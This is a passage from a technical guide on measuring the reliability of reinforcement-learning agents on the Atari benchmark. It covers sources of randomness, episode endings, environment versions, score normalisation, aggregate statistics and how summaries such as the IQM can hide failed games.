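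Both algorithms were trained from scratch with sticky actions, so the table doesn't show how an agent trained without randomness performs when randomness is added. Machado and colleagues cite an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that tested this. Agents trained in the deterministic games did significantly worse under several mild kinds of randomness. Agents trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust when conditions varied.

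Determinism in the game also makes variance and CVaR poor measures of robustness. A policy that always takes its most probable action plays an identical game every time, so a hundred evaluation episodes contain no more information than one. The variance is zero and the CVaR equals the mean. If the policy samples its actions instead, all of the variation in returns comes from the policy's randomness. A method can then reduce the variance just by making the policy less random, even if the agent gets no better at handling unexpected events.

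### Ways to add randomness

Researchers have tried several remedies, and Q*bert shows how much they differ. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life with a single hop off the edge.

| Method | What varies | Consequence in Q*bert |
|---|---|---|
| Random no-op starts | How long the agent waits before it can act | Nothing is random after the start, so an agent can still exploit bugs in the game with a perfectly timed sequence |
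| Random frame skips | How many frames each action lasts | Every action takes effect at once, but the agent can't react until it ends |
| Random actions | Whether a random action replaces the agent's choice | A random hop near the edge can kill a perfect player |
| Random delays | How long a new action takes to arrive | The agent may be unable to cancel a hop before it reaches the edge |
| Sticky actions | Whether the emulator repeats the previous action for another frame | An agent that releases the joystick before landing will probably stop in time |

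No-op starts are the weakest of these methods. If the longest wait is 30 frames, a policy that always takes its most probable action can produce at most 31 different games, however many episodes the tester runs. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still do well with no-op starts, and that these starts have no effect in Freeway. Starting from positions that human players reached gives more varied games but makes scores hard to compare. For example, a full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, but a game that starts halfway through is worth less.

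Random frame skips add randomness throughout the episode, but they complicate discounting. Discounting normally applies once per decision, so if decisions vary randomly in length, the discount per frame becomes random too. A tester relating the results to a theorem about discounted returns has to allow for this.

Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions, which also apply throughout the episode and are easy to reproduce. One of their criteria was that the randomness should not make the games harder for agents that don't rely on determinism, and they largely succeeded. DQN and a simpler learning method scored lower than in previously published results in only three games (Breakout, Gopher and Pong). Sticky actions are therefore a good test for memorisation but a mild test of reliability.

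### What a 25% repeat probability does

Suppose a Freeway agent has been standing still and now pushes up. At each frame there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the old action, "do nothing", instead of the new one. The new action is late by at least j frames only if this happens j times in a row, so

$$P(\text{delay} \ge j) = 0.25^j$$

The chance of a delay of at least one frame is 25%, of at least two frames 6.25%, and of at least three about 1.6%. Adding up these probabilities over all j gives the mean delay:

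$$0.25 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^3 + \dots = \frac{0.25}{1 - 0.25} = \frac{1}{3}\ \text{of a frame}$$

The probability of a delay of exactly k frames is 0.25^k × 0.75. Machado and colleagues print this formula with the exponent on the wrong factor, which would imply a mean delay of three frames.

At four frames per action, the emulator ignores a whole decision with probability 0.25^4, or about 0.4%. An agent that changed its action at every decision, 15 times a second, would lose one decision about every 17 seconds. A delay of ten frames, or a sixth of a second, occurs only about once in a million changes of action.

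These figures assume that the emulator draws a new random number at every frame. If an experimenter's code draws one per decision instead, the agent loses a quarter of its new decisions, which is 64 times as many as with a draw at every frame. A paper could describe either set-up as "sticky actions with probability 0.25".

According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the value of 0.25 was chosen because it was the highest setting at which human play-testers noticed no lag in the controls. The page encourages researchers to use this default and to report the value they used.

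### Bad luck that sticky actions leave out

Sticky actions can only prolong the agent's previous action. They don't hide part of the screen or directly change how a car or an opponent behaves, and they have no effect while the agent keeps repeating one action. A Freeway agent that always pushes up may start slightly late, but after that its game is deterministic.

The amount of randomness therefore depends on the policy. An agent that rarely changes action faces less of it than one that makes constant small corrections, even if the reported setting is the same. If one method's scores vary less than another's, this may be partly because its agents change action less often. A tester can check this by logging how often each agent changes action.

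Other kinds of randomness can reduce performance much more. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) modified four games and trained two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, from scratch on each version. Both agents learn a model of the game and use it to train a policy. The table gives their scores in two of the games, averaged over three training runs.

| Condition | Breakout, DreamerV3 | Breakout, STORM | Boxing, DreamerV3 | Boxing, STORM |
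|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.7 | 24.2 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| A random action replaces the agent's choice 30% of the time | 8.7 | 9.2 | 39.3 | 29.5 |
| Random events | 13.8 | 16.4 | 43.0 | 54.7 |
| A sudden change 300 steps into the episode | 14.9 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 22.4 |
| Half the screen hidden 75% of the time | 3.6 | 6.5 | 61.7 | 45.4 |

The random event in Breakout cancels a quarter of the hits on blocks, and the ball bounces back. In Boxing, it swaps the two fighters' colours six or seven times in a two-minute round. The sudden change hides the ball for much of its flight in Breakout and the opponent most of the time in Boxing. Boxing agents generally lost a smaller share of their score than Breakout agents. Barsainyan and colleagues suggest this is because a boxer can retreat and recover, whereas a Breakout player can't get a missed ball back.

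The size of these losses is uncertain. DreamerV3's score on unmodified Breakout had a standard deviation of 41.9 across runs, and the agents trained for only 100,000 steps, so some might have adapted with more practice. Ignoring a quarter of the hits also lowers the Breakout score directly, though not by three quarters. Barsainyan and colleagues' results show that the kind of randomness matters a great deal, but they don't show that an agent which copes with sticky actions fails under other kinds of noise, because the study didn't include a sticky-action condition.

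A high score under added randomness can also mislead. In Bank Heist, where the player drives around a city robbing banks, DreamerV3 averaged 850 when most frames hid the city blocks, compared with 562 in the normal game. It had learned to stay near the city gates, rob whatever was close by and move on to the next city, which avoided the part of the game that the experimenters had made harder. In Gopher, a change that sometimes cancelled the reward for filling a hole raised DreamerV3's average from 3,235 to 11,334, apparently because the agent exploited a quirk in the change. Researchers who add their own disturbances therefore need to watch recordings as well as read scores.

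In Bank Heist, Barsainyan and colleagues compared the variance of actual outcomes with the variance that each agent's model predicted. Random jumps between cities raised the true variance by about 300, but the predicted variance rose by less than 0.02. An agent that used such predictions to judge risk and act cautiously would detect almost no extra danger.

Sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25 are a sensible minimum for a claim about worst-case returns, because they make results comparable and rule out pure memorisation. A claim about reliability in general needs at least one other source of randomness, which the tester should choose before seeing any results.

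### When the episode ends

Many Atari games give the player several lives. DQN's original training ended an episode at each lost life, while its evaluation episodes lasted the whole game. Ending training episodes at a lost life can teach an agent to avoid dying, but Machado and colleagues note that it can also hurt performance and that it relies on information specific to each game. They recommend ending episodes only at game over.

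If training episodes end at a lost life, a method that limits the variance of the return limits it for one life, not for the whole game. Scores from whole games also look steadier than scores from single lives. If a game has three lives and the points from each are independent, with the same mean and standard deviation, the mean for the whole game is three times as large but the standard deviation is only about 1.7 times as large, so the spread relative to the mean falls by about 42%. A whole-game score can therefore hide one disastrous life if the other two go well. A tester interested in early failures should record the score and duration of each life separately, even when the episode continues after a life is lost.

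Time limits can hide failures completely. Machado and colleagues stopped every episode after 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) used a limit of 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes. An agent that makes fatal mistakes at random, once every ten minutes on average, would survive a five-minute episode 61% of the time but a 30-minute episode only 5% of the time. If the limit cuts off most episodes, scores may be similar simply because those games were equally long. A report should therefore give the share of episodes that reached the limit.

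*AtariBench* instead gives vision-language models exactly 30 seconds of play, starting a new game at once if one ends early. The paper argues that ending episodes at game over inflates the variation between runs, because the length of the test then depends on the player's strategy. In many games a player that survives longer has more time to score, so scores reflect differences in survival as well as skill. For example, when episodes of the shooting game Phoenix ended at game over, adding a sentence to the prompt that told Gemini 2.5 Flash to put survival first raised its average score from 177.9 to 195.4.

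The paper also compares the two endings directly for the same model.

| Game | Ending | Runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | Game over | 30 | 70.0 | 36.3 | 0.52 |
| Demon Attack | 30 seconds | 10 | 41.0 | 13.7 | 0.33 |
| Phoenix | Game over | 30 | 171.3 | 106.6 | 0.62 |
| Phoenix | 30 seconds | 10 | 198.0 | 86.6 | 0.44 |

The spread is smaller with the fixed window in both games, even relative to the mean. The evidence is limited because it covers two games and one model, and a standard deviation from ten runs is imprecise. But the reasoning behind it is sound and applies to any agent.

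The extra variation is a nuisance in some tests but not others. *AtariBench* aims to compare how well models perceive and react, so it makes sense to give each one the same amount of play. A reliability test needs to capture early deaths, and an immediate restart removes most of their effect on the score. A tester who wants to study bad outcomes should let episodes end at game over and report how long they lasted. Also reporting scores from a fixed window would show how much of the variation comes from survival time.

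Some games, such as Tennis, stay frozen until the player presses a button. In Breakout, the player must press fire at the start and after every lost life, according to the Farama Foundation. Many set-ups press the button automatically. If they press it for only one frame, sticky actions will cancel a quarter of the presses, and the resulting scores near zero will look like failures of the agent.

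### What the agent sees and what it learns from

An agent can read the screen or the console's memory. With memory input, a failure is more likely to come from a bad decision than from a misread picture, so its cause is easier to find. However, memory can contain information that the screen doesn't show, so reliability with memory input doesn't show that an agent playing from pixels would also be reliable.

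Many Atari games draw some objects only on every second frame. This looked fine on a 1970s television because the screen faded slowly, but an agent that receives single frames as pixel input may not see a missile that is still in play. Researchers usually combine two successive frames, either by averaging them or by taking the brighter value of each pixel. The ALE does neither by default. Without this step, an agent may sometimes appear reckless because it can't see the danger.

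Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 can hide risk from the learning algorithm. Suppose an agent scores 20 times in each of two episodes. In one, every reward is 10 points, for a total of 200. In the other, a 1,000-point bonus replaces one of those rewards, for a total of 1,190. After clipping, both episodes have an undiscounted return of 20, so the variance is zero and a method that penalises variance would apply no penalty. Clipping shrinks large negative rewards in the same way. Other agents divide every reward by the size of the first one they receive, which preserves the proportions but depends on that first reward being typical.

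Training software often applies these changes automatically. EnvPool's *Atari* page, for example, lists add-ons that clip rewards, end episodes at a lost life and press fire after a reset. If the code that records scores runs after such an add-on, the log may contain clipped rewards or the score for a single life. The tester should record the raw game score before an add-on changes it.

### Tuning and training length

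Bellemare and colleagues chose their settings on a few training games and then evaluated agents on the rest. Machado and colleagues still recommend this, but many researchers tune on the whole suite or even separately for each game. SLM Lab's *Atari Benchmark*, a public set of results from 2026, offers three values of λ, a setting that affects how PPO estimates advantages. For each game, it reports results for the variant it describes as best, averaged over four training runs.

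Such a table is useful for learning what PPO can achieve, but it is poor evidence of reliability because someone with a new game doesn't know which value to choose. Picking the best result also exaggerates performance. If three settings are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations too high. A claim about reliability should be based on a single group of settings used for every game, and the report should include the settings that failed.

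Measuring training length in episodes favours good agents, since they survive longer and so get more practice per episode. Machado and colleagues instead count emulator frames, including skipped ones, and let the last episode finish. They report the average score over the latest 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. These intermediate reports revealed a collapse in Centipede, where the simpler learning method's average rose to 15,600 at 100 million frames and then fell to 1,189 at 200 million.

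Their protocol suits the study of learning, but it doesn't measure the risk of a trained agent. The policy keeps changing during those 100 episodes, and DQN also takes some random actions to explore. To estimate how often a trained agent fails, the tester should freeze the policy after training and play a separate batch of episodes.

### Which version of the ALE

Researchers usually select a game by a name that ends in a version number, and the number determines several settings.

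| Name | Frames per action | Repeat probability | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 2 to 4, at random | 0.25 | Those with an effect |
| v4 | 2 to 4, at random | 0 | Those with an effect |
| NoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 | Those with an effect |
| v5, older documentation | 5 | 0.25 | All 18 |
| v5, current documentation | 4 | 0.25 | Those with an effect |

The older description of v5 comes from the documentation of Gym, a library through which many researchers have used the ALE, and the other rows come from the Farama Foundation. Since version 0.11, the ALE has provided only NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 by name, though users can recreate the others. NoFrameskip-v4 has no built-in randomness, so any result obtained without adding some may reflect memorised play.

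Scores from different versions of the Atari environments are not comparable. SLM Lab tells readers to expect scores 10–40% lower on v5 than in older benchmarks that used NoFrameskip-v4, and attributes the gap to sticky actions, frame skipping and stricter rules for ending an episode. A new method tested on v4 could therefore appear to beat an old one tested on v5 without being any better.

### Which games to use

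The full suite of 57 to 60 games gives a method the most chances to fail in an unexpected way. It also takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use fewer games or train for less time.

Atari-5 is a set of five games whose results correlate with the aggregate score for the full suite. Panahi and colleagues combined it with seven games they picked for variety, including Ms. Pac-Man for its unpredictable ghosts and Centipede for its constantly changing picture. They trained each agent ten times per game, for 50 million frames each time, a quarter of the traditional length. This is a reasonable compromise for comparing average performance, but Atari-5 shares Atari-10's weakness as a guide to the worst cases.

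A smaller set of games allows more training runs per game. With 285 runs, a tester can do five on each of 57 games or 57 on each of five. Suppose training fails one time in twenty on one game. Five runs on that game will all succeed 77% of the time, so the tester will probably miss the problem, but 57 runs will all succeed only about 5% of the time. But five games may not include any where the method is weak. With a limited number of runs, it is probably best to try the whole suite with a few runs per game, then do many more on a handful of games, including some that looked bad in the first round. The final estimates should use only the new runs.

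The Atari 100k benchmark limits training rather than the number of games. An agent gets 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, before it is evaluated, according to Barsainyan and colleagues. At four frames per step, this is one five-hundredth of the traditional 200 million frames. The benchmark measures how quickly an agent learns, and it needs little enough computation to allow many runs. It is poorly suited to claims about the worst-case behaviour of a fully trained agent, because a bad episode may only mean that the agent had not finished learning.

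### Settings that a report must state

Readers need the following details to judge a claim about reliability or to repeat the test. If any of them differ between training and evaluation, the report should give both versions.

- the version of the ALE, the full name of each environment, and any add-ons in the order in which they apply
- the source of randomness, its probability, and whether it acts once per frame or once per decision
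- the number of frames per action and the set of available actions
- the game mode and difficulty level
- pixel or memory input, including how many frames the agent sees and how the software combines them
- whether an episode ends at a lost life, at game over or after a fixed time
- the time limit in frames and the share of episodes that reached it
- whether the software presses the start button automatically
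- any clipping or scaling of rewards, the discount factor, and confirmation that the reported scores are raw game scores
- the games, the reason for choosing them, and whether the choice came before or after the first results
- the games used for tuning, and how many settings the researchers tried on each
- the length of training in frames, the number of training runs and the number of evaluation episodes per run
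- which saved policy the researchers evaluated, and whether it sampled its actions or always took the most probable one

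## Combining scores from many games

Training five agents on each of 57 games produces 285 scores in 57 different units. Most papers reduce these to one or two summary numbers. The choice of summary can determine which method appears best, and several popular summaries can hide an agent's complete failure in one game.

### The human-normalised score

Raw scores can't simply be averaged. As Fan (2021) points out in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, a game of Pong ends somewhere between −21 and 21, while Chopper Command scores go up to 999,900, so Chopper Command would swamp the average. Researchers therefore rescale each game with two reference scores:

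$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1, or 100%. The references usually come from the 2015 paper on DQN, which used a professional games tester. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5. An enhanced version of the Rainbow algorithm averages 14 points there in a table from *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a newer learning method, so its normalised score is

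$$\frac{14 - 1.7}{30.5 - 1.7} = \frac{12.3}{28.8} \approx 0.43$$

Rescaling sets how much each game counts in an average, although it never changes which of two agents is better at a single game. An agent that reached 999,900 in Chopper Command would have a normalised score of about 152, because the human reference is 7,387.8. That one game would add 2.7 to the mean over 57 games, even if the agent played at random in the other 56.

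Normalised scores can also fall below zero. In Skiing, where all raw scores are negative, an agent can do much worse than random play. In Pitfall, random play loses 229.4 points, so an agent that neither gains nor loses points gets a normalised score of 0.03.

### Two algorithms, eight games, five summaries

The table shows invented normalised scores for two algorithms, with one training run per game.

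| Game | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Algorithm A is better at most games but hopeless at three of them. Five common summaries disagree about which algorithm is better:

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | 0.95 | A |
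| Median | 1.10 | 1.00 | A |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | 0.95 | 1.00 | B |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.10 | B |
| Games won | 5 | 3 | A |

A's lead in the mean comes entirely from Game 1. If A had scored 1.5 there, its mean would be 0.86 and B would be ahead. The median is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth ranked scores, so it does not depend on how low A's three worst scores are.

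*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the IQM and the optimality gap, and did much to popularise them. The IQM drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. For A, that leaves 0.3, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3. When there are several runs per game, the IQM pools the scores from all the runs before dropping any, whereas the usual median first averages the runs within each game.

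The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, normally 1. A falls short only in its last three games, by 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, so its gap over all eight games is 2.5 divided by eight, or 0.31. Scores above the target earn no extra credit, so a high score in one game can't make up for a failure in another.

Counting wins ignores the size of each difference. A's win by 0.1 in Game 5 counts as much as its loss by 0.6 in Game 8. Counts are also noisier than they look. If each game were a coin toss between two equally good algorithms, each algorithm would have about a 28% chance of winning at least 15 of 26 games. The same caution applies to the number of games in which APO had the best worst-case results.

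### Performance profiles

A performance profile shows the whole set of scores as a curve. For each threshold τ, the tester works out the fraction of runs in each game that score above τ, and then averages these fractions over the games. For the invented scores:

| Threshold τ | Share of A's scores above τ | Share of B's scores above τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| 0.5 | 5/8 | 8/8 |
| 1.0 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
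| 1.3 | 2/8 | 0/8 |

B's curve is higher at low thresholds and A's is higher at high ones. If one curve were never below the other, every summary computed from the pooled scores would rank that algorithm at least as high as the other. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on which part of the curve a summary weights most. The median is roughly the threshold at which the curve falls to one half. If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve, and the optimality gap is the area above it between thresholds 0 and 1.

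The left end of the curve matters most for a reliability claim, because failures show up there as an early drop. But the profile doesn't show which games caused the drop. A curve that has fallen to 98% just above zero could mean that every run failed in one game out of 50, or that one run in 50 failed in every game. In the first case the agent has a specific weakness that the tester can investigate, while in the second its training is unreliable.

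### Stratified bootstrap intervals

Scores vary from one set of training runs to another, so a summary score needs an interval to show how much it might have differed with other runs. The stratified bootstrap is the usual way to compute this interval. Suppose three runs scored 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 in one game, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in another. The mean of all six scores is 0.65.

1. For each game separately, draw three scores at random from its own three, with repeats allowed. The draw might give 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 for the first game and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 for the second.
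2. Compute the summary for the new scores. Here the mean is 0.55.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions for summaries and 2,000 for the bands around a profile.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

"Stratified" means that each game's scores are drawn only from that game, so every game keeps its weight. To compare two algorithms, the tester should compute an interval for the difference between their scores, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

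Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 real runs of one algorithm on each game. Intervals for summaries over 26 games were about right with ten runs per game and too narrow with three. Intervals for a single game were much less reliable, and for many games were still too narrow with 30 runs. This is a problem for safety work, which often depends on individual games.

The interval also reflects only the variation between runs on the same games. Resampling the games as well gives much wider intervals. Because the bootstrap only reuses recorded scores, the interval will not include the risk of training collapsing if no collapse occurred in the five recorded runs.

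### What 100 runs per game revealed

In 2021 most papers on Atari 100k, the benchmark that limits training to 100,000 steps, compared median scores from three to five runs, usually without confidence intervals. Agarwal and colleagues tested how reliable these comparisons were. They trained six algorithms (DER, OTR, CURL, SPR and two versions of DrQ) 100 times on each of the 26 games, for a total of 15,600 runs of three to five hours each. They then drew small random sets of these runs to see what a researcher with only a few runs might have reported.

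The medians varied so much that some published values were far from what the algorithm typically achieves. OTR scored higher than DER in the published results, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. The median from a few runs was also biased. For SPR, the typical medians with five runs and with 100 runs differed by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a version of DrQ.

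The team also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had inflated by a known amount. With the median, they needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement reliably, and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. With the IQM, they needed far fewer runs.

Some apparent progress came from the scoring method. CURL's published result was its best score from ten evaluations during training, while DER's was its score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER scored far higher.

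Results from the traditional 200 million frames of training had similar problems. Newer algorithms tended to improve on the interquartile mean and the median, but seemed to do worse in games where they were below human level. This matters for worst-case performance, because a rising average can coincide with worse results in an agent's weakest games.

The 2021 criticism no longer applies to how careful papers report results. *From Observations to Events* (2026), for example, gives the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap on Atari 100k with stratified bootstrap intervals. It also reports performance profiles and the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another in a randomly chosen game. *ANO* (2026), which proposes a robust policy optimisation method, reports the IQM, mean, median and standard deviation of normalised scores.

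Five runs per game is still common. *NASDAQ* reports an interval for each game based on five runs. For SPR in Bank Heist, the average score is 180 and the interval runs from 34 to 432, which is probably still too narrow.

### Do rankings at 100,000 steps carry over?

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that the best algorithm after 100,000 steps is often not the best after a long training run, and that researchers working on Atari 100k chose the wrong baselines for years as a result. They compared their new methods with descendants of Rainbow, which had been designed for 200 million frames, and assumed that an algorithm that led at that scale would also be strong with little data.

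The theoretical part of the argument is about regret, the total reward an agent misses while it learns. For a simplified type of agent with d adjustable features, playing K episodes of H steps each, the best achievable regret on the hardest problems grows roughly as

$$H\left(d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\, I K\right)$$

where I is the error that remains because the features can't represent the problem exactly. The first term is the cost of learning many features, and the second is the cost of having too few. Take a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.05, and a large one with d = 40 and I = 0.01. Ignoring constants, after 10,000 episodes the small model's regret is about 2,600 per step of episode length and the large model's about 4,600. The two are equal at 100,000 episodes. After a million, the small model's regret is about 168,000 and the large model's about 103,000. The theorem shows that such reversals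 can happen, but it doesn't cover neural networks playing Atari.

Korkmaz trained seven algorithms related to DQN on Atari 100k. One of them, the dueling network from 2016, separately estimates how good a position is and how much each action adds. Three others (C51, QRDQN and IQN) learn the whole distribution of returns. This approach had the best results at 200 million frames when much of the Atari 100k research was being done.

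| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double-Q | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling network's median is more than twice that of any other algorithm. This also changes the assessment of DrQ, which adds image augmentation to a dueling network. The original DrQ paper reported an 82% gain over DER, but Korkmaz finds that DrQ gains only 11% over the plain dueling network, and scores below it when the comparison uses Agarwal and colleagues' scores for DrQ.

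Korkmaz's general point is convincing, but the claim that the dueling network is the best of the seven depends on the summary statistic, since Double-Q and C51 have higher means. All seven algorithms also learn action values, so the results don't show how rankings of policy optimisation methods such as PPO or APO would change with longer training. Researchers making claims about fully trained agents should still train them fully, since a short test may pick the wrong method.

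Korkmaz also criticises the choice of the 26 games. The benchmark's creators picked games in which either their own method or Rainbow did well. A suite chosen this way leaves out many of the games in which an agent is most likely to fail.

### Is the human baseline too weak?

A normalised score above 1 is often called "superhuman". In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) objected to this label. They found that, across 58 games, the median world record was about 44 times the usual human reference on the normalised scale. They proposed setting 100% at the world record instead of the usual reference.

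Rainbow's published median was about 200% on the usual scale but 4.2% on the record scale, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no signal for lost lives, its median on the record scale fell to 2.6%. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules.

Agarwal and colleagues kept the old baseline for their main results because players set many of the records over several hours, whereas agents normally play for at most 30 minutes. The objection is fair, but the time limit explains little of Rainbow's gap. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit and ended an episode only at game over or after five minutes without a reward, the median rose from 2.6% to 2.8%. The mean rose more, from 17% to 25%, because extra time helps a lot in a few games.

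Changing the baseline can also reorder the leading agents. Fan, who helped develop GDI-H3, reports that MuZero had a higher median than GDI-H3 on the human scale but a lower one on the record scale. Capping matters too, since Agent57 came first when scores were capped at human level but had a lower uncapped mean and median than MuZero. GDI-H3's mean on the record scale was 154%, but a few very high scores can dominate this mean too, so GDI-H3 did not necessarily beat most of the records.

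World records are the better baseline for judging a claim of superhuman skill. Neither baseline is a safety standard, so a tester who needs a minimum acceptable score to support a claim about reliability should set one for each game and explain why it is acceptable.

### Where the best scores stand in 2026

The best aggregate scores are now far above the human reference. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning rule found by automated search instead of designed by hand. The rule, Disco57, reached an IQM of 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules, according to 2026 notes on the paper. The search used the same Atari games, so the score doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar games, although the rule also worked on other benchmarks.

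With only 100,000 training steps, strong agents are close to the human reference. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) raised the interquartile mean (IQM) of the BBF agent from 0.84 to 0.96 by training five copies and averaging their value estimates. The new agent beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games, so the higher IQM does not reflect an improvement in every game. *NASDAQ* lists a mean of 1.25 for DreamerV3, but a mean can't be compared with an IQM.

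Scores are much lower on ten games that researchers have identified as especially hard. Lintunen and Machado (*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, 2026) trained an agent called Wayfarer on these games for 200 million frames, five times per game. Its median score was 0.69, its interquartile mean 0.65 and its mean 0.54, about the same as DreamerV3's. No agent in their comparison scored above zero in Pitfall.

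### How one failed game disappears

Wayfarer's worst game is Skiing, with a median score of −29,730 across runs. Random play scores −17,098 and the human −4,337, so Wayfarer's normalised score is about −0.99. DreamerV3 does about as badly, at −1.01, and both agents are much worse than random play. The IQM for ten games with five runs each drops the lowest 12 of 50 scores, which is enough to remove all five Skiing runs. Lintunen and Machado observe that Wayfarer looks better on summaries that are less sensitive to outliers. Such summaries are designed to stop a few extreme scores from dominating, but in a reliability test an extremely low score may be the most important result.

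The IQM can leave out more failures when the suite is larger. With five runs on each of 57 games, it drops the lowest 71 scores, which can include every run from as many as 14 games. To see how other measures respond to a failure, suppose that Algorithm B's invented score in Game 8 falls from 0.6 to 0.

| Measure for B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IQM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
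| Mean | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Optimality gap | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Lowest game | 0.6 | 0.0 |

A drop in one game changes the mean and the optimality gap, but the effect shrinks as the suite grows. If an agent falls from human level to random play in one of 57 games, each measure changes by less than 0.02, which is easily lost in the noise between runs. Setting negative scores to zero, as some authors do, would also make Skiing results look no worse than random play.

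Rankings based on wins are no better at exposing a failure. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to rank agents efficiently, including Elo ratings, which come from chess, and voting methods that treat each game as a voter. On real Atari data, a voting-based method called Soft Condorcet Optimization reduced ranking errors significantly faster than Elo. Both are sensible ways to find the best all-round agent, but a last-place ranking in a game doesn't show whether the agent lost narrowly or scored nothing.

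The mean of the lowest quarter of scores, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest for tracking progress on the hardest tasks, can help reveal failed games. So can the 20th percentile in Korkmaz's table, although it can miss a failure that affects fewer than one game in five. A table of every game with the score of every run is the most reliable way to reveal a failed game. A summary used to support a claim of reliability should at least name the worst game, give its score and count the games in which the agent did no better than random play.

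Even a full table can hide bad episodes, because each entry is usually an average over many episodes. In the experiment with 100 runs per game, each run's score was the mean of 100 episodes. Agarwal and colleagues note that a tester can draw a performance profile from the returns of individual episodes instead, even for a single game.

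## Measuring variability and bad outcomes

An agent's scores can vary during training, between training runs with different random seeds, and between episodes played by the finished policy. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes separate measures for each kind of variation, because they matter in different situations. An agent that keeps learning after deployment must not suddenly get worse. A researcher who can train only once needs an algorithm whose runs all turn out well. Someone who receives a finished policy cares how it will play its next episode, even if its training was erratic.

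An algorithm can be reliable in one of these ways but not another. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated robots, 30 times per task. SAC and TD3, two methods for continuous control, had the best median performance. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training, but both did relatively poorly on every reliability measure after training.

### Dispersion, sudden drops and drawdown

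For each kind of variation, Chan and colleagues measure dispersion and risk. They measure dispersion, the width of the distribution, with the interquartile range (IQR), which is the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile. They measure risk, how bad the lower tail is, with conditional value at risk (CVaR).

| What varies | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Score over training time | IQR of the changes from one evaluation to the next, within a sliding window | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of the drawdown |
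| Score between training runs | IQR across runs at the same point in training, after smoothing each curve | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Score between plays of a finished policy | IQR of the scores | CVaR of the scores |

The measure of dispersion during training uses changes in score between evaluations instead of the scores themselves, so that steady progress doesn't count as instability. A run that gains ten points at every evaluation has a dispersion of zero, even though its scores cover a wide range.

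Drawdown is the gap between the current score and the highest score so far. It captures slow declines that the CVaR of changes can miss. Suppose two training runs produce these scores at eight evaluations:

| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28 | 24 |
| Run B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Run A never loses more than 4 points at once but ends 16 points below its best. Run B loses 16 points at once and recovers immediately. With so few evaluations, the CVaR at 5% is the worst value. The CVaR of changes is therefore −4 for Run A and −16 for Run B, while the CVaR of the drawdown is −16 for both. Neither measure shows that only Run B recovered, so the final score should be reported too.

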